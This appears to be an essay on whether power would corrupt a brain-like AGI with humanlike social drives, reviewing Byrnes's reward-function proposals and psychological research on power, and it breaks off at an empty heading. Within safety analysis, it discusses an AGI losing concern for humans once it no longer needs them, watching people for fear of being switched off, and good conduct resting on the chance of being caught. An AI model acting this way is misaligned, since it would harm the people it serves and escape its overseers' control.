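# Would power corrupt a humanlike AGI? Which human mechanisms could carry over

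## What a humanlike AGI is and what "corruption by power" means

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence, an AI that could do more or less any intellectual work a person can do. It would learn and make decisions by the same broad principles as the human brain. Nobody has built one. Steven Byrnes researches what its makers should do if somebody does. His *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) describes using such an algorithm safely as an open technical problem. One answer he has explored is to give the machine an edited version of human social instincts, the built-in drives that underlie compassion, pride, shame and spite.

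Those instincts sometimes fail in powerful people. The saying that power corrupts, usually attributed to the historian Lord Acton, is too vague to settle whether power would corrupt a machine. But psychologists have developed narrower versions with specific mechanisms, and we can ask whether each mechanism would operate in an AGI with humanlike drives and far more ability than any human. Some may depend on human biology and not carry over, while others may come with the drives or arise in almost any agent that gains power.

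### A learner whose rewards a programmer writes

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part (the cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and a few other areas) starts out random and acquires its contents within a lifetime. The genes specify the contents of the steering part (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem). It holds the innate drives, of which there are probably dozens, such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good". In reinforcement learning, where a machine learning system improves by trial and reward, the counterpart of these drives is the reward function, a rule that scores what is happening as good or bad.

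*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) distinguishes between rewards, innate drives and desires, which ordinary speech mixes up. A reward is a signal in the brain. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the signal that eating sets off, not the cheese itself. An innate drive is the circuit that produces the signal. A desire is a learned concept, such as world peace or a nap, that was active just before a reward arrived and now seems good as an end in itself. On this account, a desire lasts only as long as it keeps matching a real pattern in the rewards, because the learning never stops.

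A brain-like AGI would have the same layout. It would build a model of the world, learn to predict how much reward a plan will bring, and learn to choose the plans that look best. Programmers could write any reward function they liked into the source code. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, considers the choice of reward function by far the most important place to intervene. He imagines a laboratory that already has a powerful brain-like AGI, finds it callous and deceitful, and asks him what reward function to write instead.

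Byrnes starts from two proposed human drives. Sympathy Reward makes a friend's pleasure pleasant and a friend's distress unpleasant. Someone whose friend phones with good news from the hospital feels better too, without having gained anything. Approval Reward works the same way, but it operates when the other person is thinking about oneself. Someone who realises an hour later that an important colleague's puzzling remark was a compliment feels a glow of Approval Reward, triggered by the thought alone. Byrnes traces many things to Approval Reward, including the wish for credit, much norm-following, and pride in being honest or helpful when nobody is looking.

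Byrnes would copy only some human drives. The same hypothesised brain circuit also produces pleasure in an enemy's suffering and an urge to pick fights with enemies, and he would leave both out, along with bloodlust and status-seeking if possible. He would include Approval Reward because he worries that a machine with only Sympathy Reward, caring about nothing but how people feel, might strap everyone to tables and drip heroin into them. His argument for borrowing from humans at all is only that they sometimes do things that lead to good futures, so sufficiently humanlike AGIs probably could too. He adds that human instincts have so far always come with a human body, culture and speed, and that the same drives may produce different behaviour without them.

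Rough equality of power is another of those human circumstances. In an online forum exchange about prosocial AI, one participant asked whether human prosocial values look the way they do, and stay stable within a lifetime, only because people evolved and live among many others about as powerful as themselves. Someone replied with a point from game theory, that trusting others is a bad policy when conditions are harsh on people who are easily exploited. But that danger faces the weaker party, and the worry here is about the stronger one, which has little to fear. Another commenter called "power corrupts" a trite saying, but took it as a possible sign that human social behaviour is not very stable as capability increases, so that human social instincts would not be enough by themselves. The commenter thought simulations might show where the limits lie, or help engineers to extend them. Byrnes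 lists a version of the problem among the ways his own proposal could fail, since good conduct may depend partly on a slim chance of being caught.

### Power over people, and what resembles it

The comment shifts from power to capability, which is a different thing. Overbeck (2010), in *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power*, reports that no discipline has agreed on one definition of power, but that the most common in social psychology is outcome control, the ability to decide what another person gets. Someone can have this power without using it, so a boss who could fire an employee has it even without firing anyone. The definition also suits laboratory experiments, because an experimenter can give one volunteer power by letting them decide another's pay.

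According to Pratto (2020), the predominant view is that power is a property of a social relationship, not of an agent. Magee and Galinsky (2008), in *Social Hierarchy*, give the example of a manager who can assign people to a high-profile project. The manager has power only over employees who want to be on it. Power also shrinks when the weaker party can get the same thing from someone else.

Outcome dependence is the degree to which a person's own results depend on what someone else does. A person can have high control over someone and still depend on them, as when two business partners can each ruin the other. Overbeck notes that psychologists have mostly studied the lopsided case, in which the weak depend on the strong and the strong depend on nobody, even though real managers' pay often depends on how well their subordinates work. This is a flaw in the research when it is applied to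 human organisations, but it may make the research more useful for understanding a vastly more capable AGI, whose position is closer to the lopsided case than to ordinary office life.

Status is the respect or admiration that other people give. Magee and Galinsky distinguish it from power because status depends entirely on how others see the actor, whereas power rests on resources the actor holds. Power over people also differs from general capability. Overbeck draws on an old distinction between "power over", the control of other people, and "power to", the ability to carry out action. For example, a brilliant engineer alone on an island can do a lot but has no power over anyone.

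Four familiar figures show how far these can come apart, with the AGI added for comparison.

| | Control over the others' outcomes | Dependence on them | Status | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, towards a defendant | Great | Very low | Usually high | Ordinary |
| Rich hermit, towards the nearest village | Almost none | Very low | Uncertain | Ample means, ordinary abilities |
| Celebrity, towards fans | Small | High | High | Ordinary |
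| Parent, towards an infant | Nearly total | Low in material terms | Varies | Ordinary |
| Highly capable AGI, towards humans | Potentially nearly total | Very low | Open | Far above human |

The judge is the clearest case of power, though a judge who doesn't depend on the defendant still answers to higher courts. The hermit is rich and needs no one, but he has no power because he decides nothing about anyone's life. He would have power over a poor neighbour if he offered to pay their rent. The celebrity depends on admirers, which is nearly the reverse of the judge's position, although fame can become power once people want things the celebrity can give them.

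Parenthood is evidence against the view that outcome control corrupts by itself. Few people have more of this control than the parent of a newborn, yet most parents do not stop caring. A parent's happiness depends partly on the child's, so the parent has a stake in the welfare of someone who can offer nothing in trade. If Sympathy Reward worked as Byrnes hopes, it would give an AGI a similar stake in the welfare of people it didn't otherwise need. Whether power would corrupt the AGI depends largely on whether that stake would survive in the AGI's position.

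The human evidence also has a gap here, because people who rise to high office do not become much cleverer on the way up. They change mainly in what they control and whom they need. Studies of the powerful are therefore evidence about power over others, and they apply to greater capability only so far as it brings that kind of power. Greater capability plausibly would give an AGI such power, either because people came to rely on what it could provide or because they could no longer stop it from taking what it wanted.

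### Corruption as a loss of regard

Psychologists who study whether power corrupts look at a broader range of behavior than bribe-taking, and often at milder changes, such as lower regard for others. Overbeck cites a 1972 study in which David Kipnis compared power holders who could reward and punish with others who had only the authority of their position. Those who could reward and punish used harsher tactics, appreciated their subordinates less and were less interested in knowing them as people.

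Regard for other people includes noticing them (attention), grasping their point of view (understanding) and giving weight to their welfare (concern). A con artist studies a victim closely and understands them well, but has no concern for them. An uncle who gives everyone the presents he would like to receive has plenty of concern but little understanding. The difference between understanding and concern matters more for an AGI than for a person, because a very capable AGI might easily model people in fine detail. Its success in predicting them would then be no evidence that it cared about them.

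The parts affect one another. In Byrnes's account, Sympathy Reward fires only when someone is thinking about the other person and registers them as a person, and it weakens when the other person seems unimportant. A drop in attention could therefore reduce concern even if the drive is intact.

Power corrupts an AGI, in this sense, only if gaining power lowers its regard for people. A powerful AGI could therefore cause a disaster without having been corrupted. The machine with the heroin drips still cares how people feel, but its idea of their good is too narrow, and it might have had that idea when it was weak.

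### Fiske's account of why the powerful stop looking

The best-known theory of how that could happen starts from attention. Fiske (1993), in *Controlling other people*, argued that people without power watch those who control their outcomes, because they want to predict and influence what will happen to them. They therefore form detailed impressions of the powerful. Powerful people pay less attention to those below them, so they fall back more easily on stereotypes. Fiske gave three reasons for this: they can control their own outcomes without knowing much about the people below them, they have too many other demands on their attention to attend to those people, and they may not want to if they have a strong need for dominance.

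Overbeck and Park (2001), in *When Power Does Not Corrupt*, use a boss and employees to illustrate the argument that power encourages stereotyping. The boss has many employees to keep track of, while each employee probably has only one boss, so stereotyping saves the boss effort. The boss also controls the employees' pay and assignments but does not depend on them for his or her own results. People with dominant personalities may also be more likely both to seek such jobs and to stereotype. Fiske added that stereotyping is itself a way to exert control and justifies the existing order, so power and stereotyping reinforce each other.

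Fiske's theory is directly about attention and understanding. Concluding that the powerful also lose concern for others, let alone become cruel, takes a further step. Overbeck and Park doubt that even the loss of attention is a general rule. They argue that bosses have duties and that nobody can lead a group well while knowing nothing about its members. In two of their experiments, volunteers with power were better at telling individuals apart than those without. They add that even tyrants must maintain the forces that protect them and behave as those forces expect. This is a good objection for humans, but an AGI that could run its own defences and supply its own needs would not depend even on guards, as a tyrant does.

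Fiske's reasons also don't apply equally to an AGI. Its position seems to remove the need to attend to others, and greater capability would reduce that need further. Overload depends on how much the system can process, which its makers might increase. A need for dominance is a motive that the AGI might not have.

### Three routes from humans to machines

The most direct way an AGI could acquire a human mechanism is by having a human drive copied into it. If programmers wrote a desire for dominance into the reward function, or a drive that produced this desire as a side effect, power would corrupt the AGI for the same reason it corrupts humans. The remedy is to change the reward function, but it is hard to know which drives have which side effects.

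An AGI could also learn corrupt behaviour from humans. Byrnes suggests letting it watch many online videos and talk with live people, which would show it how bosses treat staff and how conquerors treat the conquered. It could pick up those habits without any drive towards them. His theory gives some reason to doubt that they would last, since an attitude that brings no reward should fade with further learning. However, the AGI would keep the knowledge and any habits that brought reward.

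In the remaining route, the same situation could produce the same result in almost any agent, humanlike or not. Byrnes gives a harmless example of this reasoning when he remarks that any goal-seeking agent will want to avoid confusion, because confusion gets in the way of nearly every goal. Something similar may hold for attention. An agent with limited attention does best to direct it where it affects the agent's goals, and people who can neither help nor hinder the agent make little difference to those goals. Such causes are situational drivers, and removing a drive does not remove them. But if the agent's goals include those people's welfare, attending to them serves its goals.

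Researchers disagree about how much a designer could decide by writing the reward function. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy, meaning feeling another's emotions as if they were one's own, arises naturally from how brains learn about reward, so evolution did not have to build it specially. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains can attach different feelings to similar situations, much as a person can like feta and dislike tofu. If Millidge is right, a brain-like AGI might develop some empathy without its designers building it in. But on Byrnes's view, its concern for people will last only as long as its reward function keeps supporting it, so whether power corrupts it would depend on how great power affects the drives its designers gave it.

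## How well established the effect is in humans

Humans are the only agents with humanlike drives that anyone has observed gaining power, so the case for expecting power to corrupt an AGI has to start with studies of people. Those studies give weaker support than the saying "power corrupts" would suggest. Different studies test whether power makes people worse at understanding others, less compassionate, or less generous, and their results are inconsistent.

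### Seeing things from someone else's side

The best-known evidence on how power affects understanding of other people comes from *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee, Inesi and Gruenfeld, 2006). In one experiment, 57 students wrote about either a time they had power over another person or a time another person had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Someone who has an onlooker in mind draws the E so that the onlooker can read it, while someone who draws it as if reading from inside their own head produces a letter that looks backwards to anyone facing them. In the high-power group, 33% drew the E for themselves, compared with 12% of the low-power group. Because the sample was small, that gap amounts to about six students.

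Another experiment in the same paper used a story about a restaurant. The reader and a colleague have a bad meal at a place that the colleague's friend recommended, and the colleague e-mails the friend to say it was "marvelous, just marvelous". The reader knows this is sarcasm, but the friend has no way of knowing. Among 42 students, those who had written about having power expected the friend to find the message less sincere than the others did (3.74 against 4.84 on the rating scale). They apparently assumed that the friend knew what they knew. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and psychologists conventionally consider a difference of about 0.8 large.

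*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the restaurant experiment with 2,969 people from 20 student pools in the United States and Canada and from an online panel. The high-power group averaged 3.75 and the low-power group 3.80. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.10. Even the top of that interval is about an eighth of the original effect.

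These volunteers did the task in the middle of a session with nine other tasks, which might have erased any feeling of power. They were still paying attention, though, because in the same session they showed a strong Stroop effect, meaning that they were slower to name the colour of a word's letters when the word spelled out a different colour. The length of their essays about power made no difference to the result either. Both groups in the repeat answered almost exactly as the powerful students had in 2006. The samples differ, so the comparison is loose, but the original low-power group stood out from the other three.

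FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists this as the only repeat of the 2006 paper and marks it as failed, but that repeat did not test the letter E. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, a conference poster by Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), did. It combined a direct repeat in person with adapted versions for online volunteers in the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio, which would be 1 if power made no difference, was 0.85, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.33. The percentages from 2006 give an odds ratio of about 3.6, or 0.28 if one divides the other way round, and the interval excludes both. There could still be a modest effect, but probably not one as large as the 2006 paper reported.

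### Reading feelings and sharing them

Empathic accuracy is the ability to judge correctly what another person feels or thinks. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* (Bombari, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2013) lists 16 results on whether power changes this ability or a closely related one. Power lowered performance in six results (three of them Galinsky's own), raised it in five and made no significant difference in five.

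Two of the studies on the list had people recall an episode of power and then identify emotions on the same standard test. One found that power made people worse at identifying emotions, and the other found that it made them better. Bombari and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, in which powerful people were slightly more accurate than powerless ones. The correlation was only 0.07, and results varied greatly between studies. The effect did not differ significantly between studies of dominant personality, actual position and a feeling of power induced in the laboratory.

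Bombari and colleagues suspect that the studies disagree because their tasks require different skills. Recognising a facial expression may rely mostly on mirroring, an automatic inner imitation of the other person, while working out what someone knows relies more on inference. Power might improve one skill and impair the other, though they present this as a hypothesis and call for experiments to test it. In one study they list, power holders were worse at reading their subordinates' signals because the subordinates sent ambiguous ones. People who were afraid of an AGI might likewise hide what they felt, and it would then understand them less well even if power had not changed it.

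None of this shows whether powerful people share other people's feelings, which neuroscientists have tried to measure more directly. Motor resonance is the faint activity in a person's own movement system when they watch someone else move. Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi (2014) measured it by applying magnetic pulses to the motor cortex of a few dozen volunteers as they watched a hand squeeze a rubber ball. Those who had just written about having power showed less resonance than those who had written about lacking it. The result is intriguing, but motor resonance with a hand movement is very different from caring about the person making it.

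*The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others' Pain* (Ma, Wu and Zhang, 2019) came closer to measuring concern. The study recorded the brain waves of 38 students, 19 in each power group, as they looked at pictures of hands and feet in painful and painless situations. The painful pictures produced a distinct response, but power did not significantly change that response or how much pain the students thought they were seeing. The powerful group had a somewhat stronger early visual response to both kinds of picture, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. With only 19 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, so it can't rule out a moderate loss of empathy, but it is evidence against the idea that feeling powerful eliminates empathy.

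Some recent evidence points the other way. Guo and Yun (2026), in *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence*, had 146 Chinese students write about having or lacking power and then rate statements such as "Right now, I feel sensitive to others' emotions". The high-power group averaged 4.14 out of 7 and the low-power group 5.33, a gap of 1.45 standard deviations, which is very large for this field. Yet the essays changed how powerful the students felt by only 0.55 standard deviations. It would be odd for a small change in felt power to cause a far larger change in empathy, so it is more likely that the essay topics directly caused at least part of the gap. Students who had just spent 200 words remembering how it felt to be under another person's control had been thinking about emotions, which may have raised their ratings. Gerben van Kleef's work on how powerful people react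 to a stranger's distress uses a better measure, and it mainly concerns why they might avoid sympathy.

### Giving and taking

Generosity is easier to measure, since researchers can count money or minutes of help. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 48 papers with 106 effects and 14,871 participants. It included theses and conference papers as well as journal articles, which reduces the risk of counting only striking results. The behaviours included donating, cooperating and forgiving. All the experiments compared people who felt temporarily powerful with people who felt temporarily powerless.

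The average effect was −0.08 standard deviations, a very slight drop in generosity that was not statistically significant. But the results varied widely between experiments. Based on the variances that Zhu and colleagues report, the underlying effects have a standard deviation of about 0.67, so power seems to make people considerably meaner in some kinds of experiment and considerably kinder in others. Age, sex, culture, the method of inducing power and the type of good deed did not explain the differences, but two features of the situation did.

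| Experiments in which | Effects | Average effect of power on generosity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions combined | 106 | −0.08 | −0.26 to 0.11 |
| Others could see the good deed | 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 to 1.17 |
| Nobody could see it | 13 | −0.37 | −0.76 to 0.02 |
| The request stressed benefits to the giver | 11 | 0.72 | 0.33 to 1.12 |
| The request stressed benefits to others | 6 | −0.07 | −0.43 to 0.30 |

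Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that power makes people focus on their own goals, including looking good, so powerful people give more when giving makes them look good. If so, power doesn't reduce generous behaviour across the board, but it may change the reason for it. That change would matter a great deal in an agent that no longer cared what others thought of it.

These patterns are tentative. The ten effects for visible good deeds come from four papers. Two of those, a thesis by Yang Chi and an article by Yang and colleagues, have the same group sizes and the same proportions of women in the study-by-study table, so they may report the same experiments twice, even though Zhu and colleagues meant to exclude duplicates. These two papers also supply the largest effects in the group. Five of the eleven effects for self-interested requests come from conditions in which others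 could also see the deed, so the two patterns partly overlap. The same table has some careless entries, such as an effect of −0.88 with an interval from 0.62 to 1.14, where somebody seems to have reversed the sign of the effect or the interval but not both. The finding of no clear average effect rests on far more data than the finding about visibility.

The meta-analysis also doesn't show whether power and status have the same effect, because it covers only power. The two usually come together in ordinary life, and a selfish executive might be guarding a reputation. Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, tried to separate them by studying good deeds that do nothing for a person's standing or even damage it. Across several experiments with 824 people, those in high-power roles were more likely than those in high-status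 roles to help somebody or prevent harm when doing so would hurt their own reputation. In one experiment, they were also more likely to do so than people with low power or low status.

Hadar and colleagues then had 150 people play an anonymous dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. People who felt more powerful gave more, and people who felt they had higher status gave less. Among 1,135 Twitter users, those with higher status on the platform took longer to speak up for a good cause. The Twitter data don't measure power, and the result from the dictator game is a correlation, so generous people may just feel more powerful. It also fits poorly with the negative average that Zhu and colleagues found for unseen good deeds. Still, the experiments make sense, because admirers can withdraw their admiration, so a person who depends on it has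 something to lose by doing an unpopular good deed. A person with secure control over resources risks less by doing it, but the same security would also let them do an unpopular bad deed.

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports some of the clearest evidence that power corrupts. Volunteers played for real money in groups where a leader decided everyone's payouts and could choose an option that raised the leader's own earnings while shrinking the group's total. The experimenters varied the leader's power by changing the number of followers and how much freedom the leader had to impose a decision. In a study with 478 people, more followers and more freedom each predicted more corrupt choices.

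A second study, with 240 people, followed leaders over time. Honest people made fewer antisocial choices at first, but according to Bendahan and colleagues their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high baseline testosterone. An AGI clearly could control many people and have wide freedom to decide for them, even if it has nothing like testosterone.

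It isn't clear, though, that these leaders lost regard for their followers. More power lets a leader gain more by behaving badly, so someone whose concern for others hadn't changed might still take more when more was available. The result is the same for the followers, but the difference matters to a designer, who needs to know whether the agent's concern has weakened or was never strong enough.

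### Whether the powerful or the powerless changed

Nearly all the experiments on generosity and most of the well-known ones on perspective-taking compare people with high and low power. If the high-power group scores lower on empathy, we can't tell from the comparison alone whether power reduced empathy or powerlessness increased it. Fiske's account of watchful subordinates would suggest the latter.

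In *Low power individuals in social power research*, Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018) reviewed the literature and found that many studies lack the control groups needed to separate the effects of having power from those of lacking it, yet researchers mostly credit the effects to high power. In an earlier version, they concluded that studies with a neutral group but no low-power group still overestimate the effect of having power. The cleanest design includes high-power, low-power and neutral groups. Four results on Bombari's list come from studies with this design, if a group with equal power counts as neutral. Power improved people's reading of others in two of the results, made no significant difference among men in the third, and made women less accurate in the fourth.

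*Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, from the University of Melbourne, describes an experiment with a better comparison group than most. The researchers told all 206 participants that they had achieved the best score on a leadership test. They made half of them the "boss" of a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards, and told the other half that everyone would have equal control, so the comparison group had no reason to feel powerless. The researchers concluded that power can corrupt by increasing narcissism, and that people high in testosterone are the most susceptible. Unfavourable findings about power therefore don't all come from comparing powerful people with powerless ones.

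The distinction matters for an AGI because it would probably start with little power, depending on its makers for electricity, hardware and approval. If powerlessness makes humanlike agents unusually attentive to people, an AGI tested at that stage would be unusually attentive too, and would lose some of that attentiveness once it no longer needed people. This could cause trouble even if the AGI remained as attentive as an ordinary independent person, because its makers would be relying on a measurement taken when its regard for others was highest.

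### Remembered power and real power

Many of these studies induce a sense of power through a short writing task. In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) asked participants in some experiments to write at least 300 characters, or roughly 50 words. In another experiment, participants took an average of 84 seconds to list two episodes of power or powerlessness, and a little over three minutes to list eight.

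Lammers and colleagues, who include Galinsky, defend the method by arguing that replications can fail because some volunteers struggle to recall a time when they had power and take that as a sign that they have little. When the memory came easily, writing about power made people more confident, slower to comply with a landlord's request to move out, and more willing to excuse speeding. These effects shrank or tended to reverse when the memory was hard to recall. Difficulty of recall may well explain some failed replications, although none of the four experiments tested perspective-taking. But if the effect depends on how easily a memory comes to mind, it has more to do with how people judge themselves than with what control over others does to them, which makes it less useful for learning about rulers.

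A student who has written such an essay has no more control over other people than before, and needs them no less. Nobody has started flattering the student, who has also had no time to learn what goes unpunished. A ruler makes thousands of decisions and sees the results of each. In a brain-like agent, which never stops learning and whose rewarded habits grow stronger, this slow accumulation could matter much more than any passing feeling, and a half-hour experiment would miss it. Years in office could also make a ruler less corrupt, since they bring duties, experience and personal ties to the people governed. Schaerer, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Contextualizing social power research within organizational behavior*, similarly criticise their own field for relying on experiments with very little context, even though power in real organisations is more complex and keeps changing.

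The failed replications show that a brief reminder of power has little or no effect on perspective-taking. Neither they nor the successful experiments show what thirty years of absolute rule would do.

### Why tyrants are poor evidence

The cruelty of many historical rulers is hard to interpret as evidence that power corrupts, because rulers are not a random sample of people. Most of them competed for power, and that competition may favour people who never cared much about others. Stalin had millions of people killed or imprisoned once he ruled the Soviet Union, but in 1907, long before he held any office, he helped organise an armed robbery in Tiflis in which people died. His record fits equally well with power having made him worse and with an already ruthless man having gained the means to act on a large scale.

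Selection also continues after people gain power. A ruler who hesitates to jail rivals may lose the throne to one of them, so history books contain more about the rivals. A person may also have had bad traits all along and shown them only once nobody could stop them. To distinguish these possibilities from real corruption, researchers would need to know what rulers were like before they gained power, or to assign power at random. Hereditary monarchy comes closest to random assignment, but royal families raise their heirs to rule, so the effects of power are hard to separate from those of upbringing.

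Experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter assigns power by chance. The money game matters despite its small scale because its leaders did not compete for their positions, and giving them more power still led to more corrupt choices. But laboratory experiments give people very little power, and nobody has randomly assigned the enormous power that some people have held in history.

An AGI would also go through a selection process. Companies might keep and expand the systems that win customers or outcompete rivals. If ruthlessness helped with that, the systems that became most powerful could have been callous before they had much power. Watching for later changes would then not be enough, and developers would need to examine a system's motives early.

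### What an argument about AGI may assume

An argument about AGI should not assume that power generally makes humanlike minds lose regard for others. The best-known experimental findings that power impairs people's understanding of others have not held up, and pooled studies lean very slightly toward the opposite effect. Studies of whether power reduces shared feeling are small or rely on self-reports. The average effect of power on generosity is near zero.

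It is safe to make the weaker assumption that control over others makes some people behave worse under some conditions. The money game shows this, and the wide spread of results on generosity fits with it. That may be enough for a safety argument. A near-zero average effect is reassuring about a large population of managers, where the kinder ones offset the harsher ones, but much less reassuring about many copies of an AGI with the same drives. If those drives responded badly to power, all the copies would respond badly together.

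Assuming that weak effects in the laboratory will stay weak would be just as unsafe. No experiment has let volunteers decide everything about other people's lives while needing nobody and expecting never to need anybody. The human averages therefore give no usable estimate of how likely an AGI would be to change. Anyone arguing that it would change has to name a particular mechanism, say what triggers it in people, and show that the AGI's drives and circumstances would trigger it too.

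## Less need to attend to others

Fiske gives several reasons why powerful people pay less attention to those below them. The one that fits an AGI best is that they can get what they want without paying attention. Predicting another person well takes effort, because the useful details are often the ones that contradict a first impression. A tenant who needs repairs finds out that the gruff landlord gives way to a polite letter, but the landlord, who has a waiting list, has no such reason to learn about the tenant. People who stop depending on others lose this reason to make the effort, and so they keep their first impressions.

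Nobody in this story has to dislike the weak or enjoy ruling them. The mechanism is therefore a good candidate for a situational driver.

### What dependence does to attention

Experimental evidence that people pay more attention to those they depend on predates Fiske's theory of power. In *Outcome dependency and attention to inconsistent information*, Erber and Fiske (1984) ran two studies with 102 undergraduates, some of whom depended on another person for their results. Dependence made the students pay more attention to information that contradicted their expectations of that person, but made no difference to their attention to information that matched. In the second study, the students also thought aloud, and the dependent ones said more about what the other person was like in general when they came across something unexpected. Some of them reconciled the unexpected information with their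 view of the person and others didn't, but both groups thought harder about it.

Neuberg and Fiske (1987), in *Motivational Influences on Impression Formation*, used a stronger stereotype. Their volunteers expected to meet a young man who had been hospitalized for schizophrenia, and learned about him from written profiles or videotapes. Under conditions where people usually judge such a man by the label, volunteers who depended on him for a short task judged him by his own attributes and spent longer on information about them. Another experiment gave volunteers the goal of forming an accurate impression, without varying dependence, and this also led them to judge the man as an individual. Neuberg and Fiske concluded that dependence works by making people want to be accurate, so anything else that makes an agent want to be accurate about a person could replace it.

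These experiments show that giving people a reason to pay attention to others makes them do so, but none of the experiments gave anyone power. Goodwin, Gubin and colleagues did that in *Power Can Bias Impression Processes* (2000). In one of their designs, as Overbeck and Park describe it, some volunteers had 30% of the say in hiring high school interns and others had none. All the volunteers read application files, two of which contained information that fitted stereotypes of Hispanic people. Those with a say spent relatively more time on that information.

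In another of the experiments, volunteers rated how much they liked various character traits and college majors, and then learned the traits and majors of four people. Powerless volunteers liked or disliked these people almost entirely for their traits, while powerful volunteers gave equal weight to their majors.

The idea that independent people settle for categories fits the second result better than the first. Losing the need to look should make people skip the surprising details, but it doesn't explain why they would linger over the familiar ones. The subtitle of the 2000 paper distinguishes stereotyping "by default" from stereotyping "by design". Lost need explains only the default kind, because stereotyping by design takes effort and so requires a motive, such as wanting to justify a decision. The internship experiment also seems to have varied control more than dependence, since neither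 group had much to gain or lose from applicants they would never meet.

### Powerful people who look closely

In the first of their studies on power, Overbeck and Park had 82 students spend more than an hour exchanging e-mails as either a professor or a student. The participants thought they were writing to other volunteers, but a program sent them scripted messages from four fictional correspondents. Each correspondent had a personality (irresponsible, rigid, competent or unintelligent) and revealed the same facts whether presented as a student or a professor. For example, participants playing professors heard from Jim, who had left his paper until the last minute and couldn't meet on Friday afternoon because he was playing golf. Participants playing students got the same excuse from Dr. Smith. Those playing professors decided every request and didn't depend on the students for anything,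 so they had outcome control without outcome dependence.

The professors knew their correspondents better than the students did, the opposite of what we would expect if attention simply followed dependence. On average, the professors recalled 5.76 of the 12 facts relevant to the requests, and the students recalled 1.59. When they saw those facts on the computer and had to identify who had supplied each one, the professors got 8.48 right and the students got 4.68. The professors were also better at matching personalities to people and at seeing which correspondents resembled each other.

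In the first study, the undergraduates may have found it more exciting to play a professor than to play themselves. Those playing professors also had to use the facts to answer, whereas those playing students could skim the verdict. A second study addressed both objections by using judges and attorneys, roles none of the volunteers had held, and by having the attorneys summarise each reply and write down what they would do next. The judges still recalled more of the relevant facts than the attorneys did, 5.34 against 2.55.

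In the third study, the judges also had to run the court. Both groups received memos alongside the e-mails, on matters such as how to cover a retiring colleague's caseload. The judges had to settle these matters, while the attorneys only had to know what the judges had decided. The judges now said that 53% of their concern went to the e-mails, compared with 64% for the attorneys, and their advantage mostly disappeared. They still remembered more of what had happened (4.65 of 6 relevant facts against 3.56), but they were no better at saying who had done it, and on one measure the attorneys told the correspondents apart better. The task may have been too easy to show much difference, since this study had fewer correspondents and e-mails, and both groups matched about five facts out of six to the right person.

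Workload alone doesn't seem to explain the change. In a further study, Overbeck and Park gave volunteers the meaningless task of remembering digits, and the powerful kept nearly all of their advantage. They lost it only when the extra work was part of their own responsibilities. In a pilot study, volunteers whose power the experimenters had emphasised reported feeling more responsible to the people under them and more concerned with meeting their needs.

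So attention seems to follow need, but the need can come from a job as well as from dependence on others. A professor who has to rule on Jim's request needs to know why Jim is late, even though Jim can do nothing for the professor. Overbeck and Park expect powerful people to know their subordinates well in schools, law firms and other places where people are the main asset, and less well in factories that treat workers as interchangeable. An AGI whose job was to help particular people would be more like a powerful person in a school. But people who neglect their duties can lose their jobs, while perhaps nobody could remove a vastly capable AGI, in which case it would keep doing the job only if it wanted to.

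Close attention also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Overbeck and Park discuss Ann Hopkins, who sued the accounting firm Price Waterhouse for sex discrimination. Her superiors knew her as an individual, including how she dressed and behaved, and held it against her that she wasn't feminine enough.

### The argument that an AGI would not look

For an AGI, the argument from lost need runs as follows.

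1. An agent attends to others only so far as it needs them.
2. A vastly capable AGI would not need humans.
3. Therefore it would not attend to humans.

Less need to attend to others would lead to a loss of concern only if concern fades without attention. Byrnes's account of Sympathy Reward supports that premise.

The argument looks convincing because it uses "need" in a broad sense in the first premise and a narrow sense in the second. In the narrow sense, an agent needs another person when its own results depend on that person. The second premise is then plausible, at least once the AGI can run its own power plants and chip factories, but the first is false even for humans. The role-playing professors did not depend on their students, and the volunteers with an accuracy goal did not depend on the former patient. In the broad sense, "need" covers anything the agent must know to get what it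 wants. The first premise is then nearly a truism, but nobody can assert the second without knowing what the AGI wants. For example, an AGI that wanted people to live well would need to know a great deal about them.

Attention to others could also be a drive in its own right. In an online exchange about what motivates a powerful learner, Byrnes guessed that even the simplest workable reward function would include curiosity and some drive to pay attention to humans and their language, because a merely curious machine could be curious about anything. It might study trees or the distribution of pebbles forever, or run endless patterns in its own head. The other participant thought curiosity and a general drive to gain influence over one's surroundings would be enough. If Byrnes is right, designers would have to build in some interest in people just to get a capable system, and that interest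 would not lapse when the system stopped needing them. But the system need not care about people's welfare to be interested in them, just as a linguist can study a language without caring how its speakers are doing.

In its narrow sense, the second premise is also weaker than it looks. An AGI with no use for people might still fear that they would try to switch it off or build a rival, and so watch them closely. But an AGI that did need people might need them only as a group. A life insurer, for example, depends on how long its customers live, but it needs mortality tables and has no reason to get to know any of the customers.

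### What a little concern does to the sum

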